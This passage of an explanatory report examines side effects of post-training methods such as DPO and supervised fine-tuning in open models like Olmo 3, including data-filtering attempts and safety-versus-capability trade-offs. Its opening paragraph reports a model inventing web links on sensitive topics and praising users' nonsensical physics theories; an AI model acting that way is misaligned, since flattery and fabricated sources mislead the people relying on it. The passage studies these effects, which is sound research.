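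Several other unwanted behaviours were harder to remove. After DPO, the model invented more web links when people asked for help with sensitive topics, and it praised users for nonsensical physics theories. It also wrote more fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out the fan fiction didn't stop DPO from encouraging it, perhaps because the supervised data contained many more such stories and other preference pairs rewarded related writing.

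When the researchers trained a model to use less of one kind of formatting, such as bold text, it often used fewer tables and emojis too. A developer who adjusts one objective this way may therefore unintentionally change others.

Rosser and Lee found similar limits in a simplified version of Olmo 3's supervised stage. They scored training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. This mostly failed to remove the behaviours, with refusal the main exception. Goodfire's success with safety may therefore be partly due to the behaviour it chose.

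### Gaps in the public record

Large runs reveal side effects that a two-objective experiment would miss because nobody plans to measure them. They are much less useful for measuring control over trade-offs, because comparing a model before and after DPO combines the effects of the prompts, the labels and the amount of training, whereas a benchmark sweep deliberately varies the weight between objectives.

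Ai2's experiments with the data mix come closest to a sweep. In one, the team added different kinds of examples to a base mix for supervised fine-tuning. Adding safety data lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0 and an instruction-following score from 61.7 to 56.0. The published comparison gives no safety score, so these losses can't be weighed against any gain in safety. The team also tested only one amount of safety data, and used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO.

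Few other developers publish enough to repeat Goodfire's analysis. *Fixing It in Post* notes that most of the post-training datasets behind leading models, open and closed, are not public. The open recipes may also be falling behind. Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, says that recipes have changed more in the past year than in the previous three. He cites an outside estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. The estimate doesn't cover whether either company uses direct methods or how it balances objectives.
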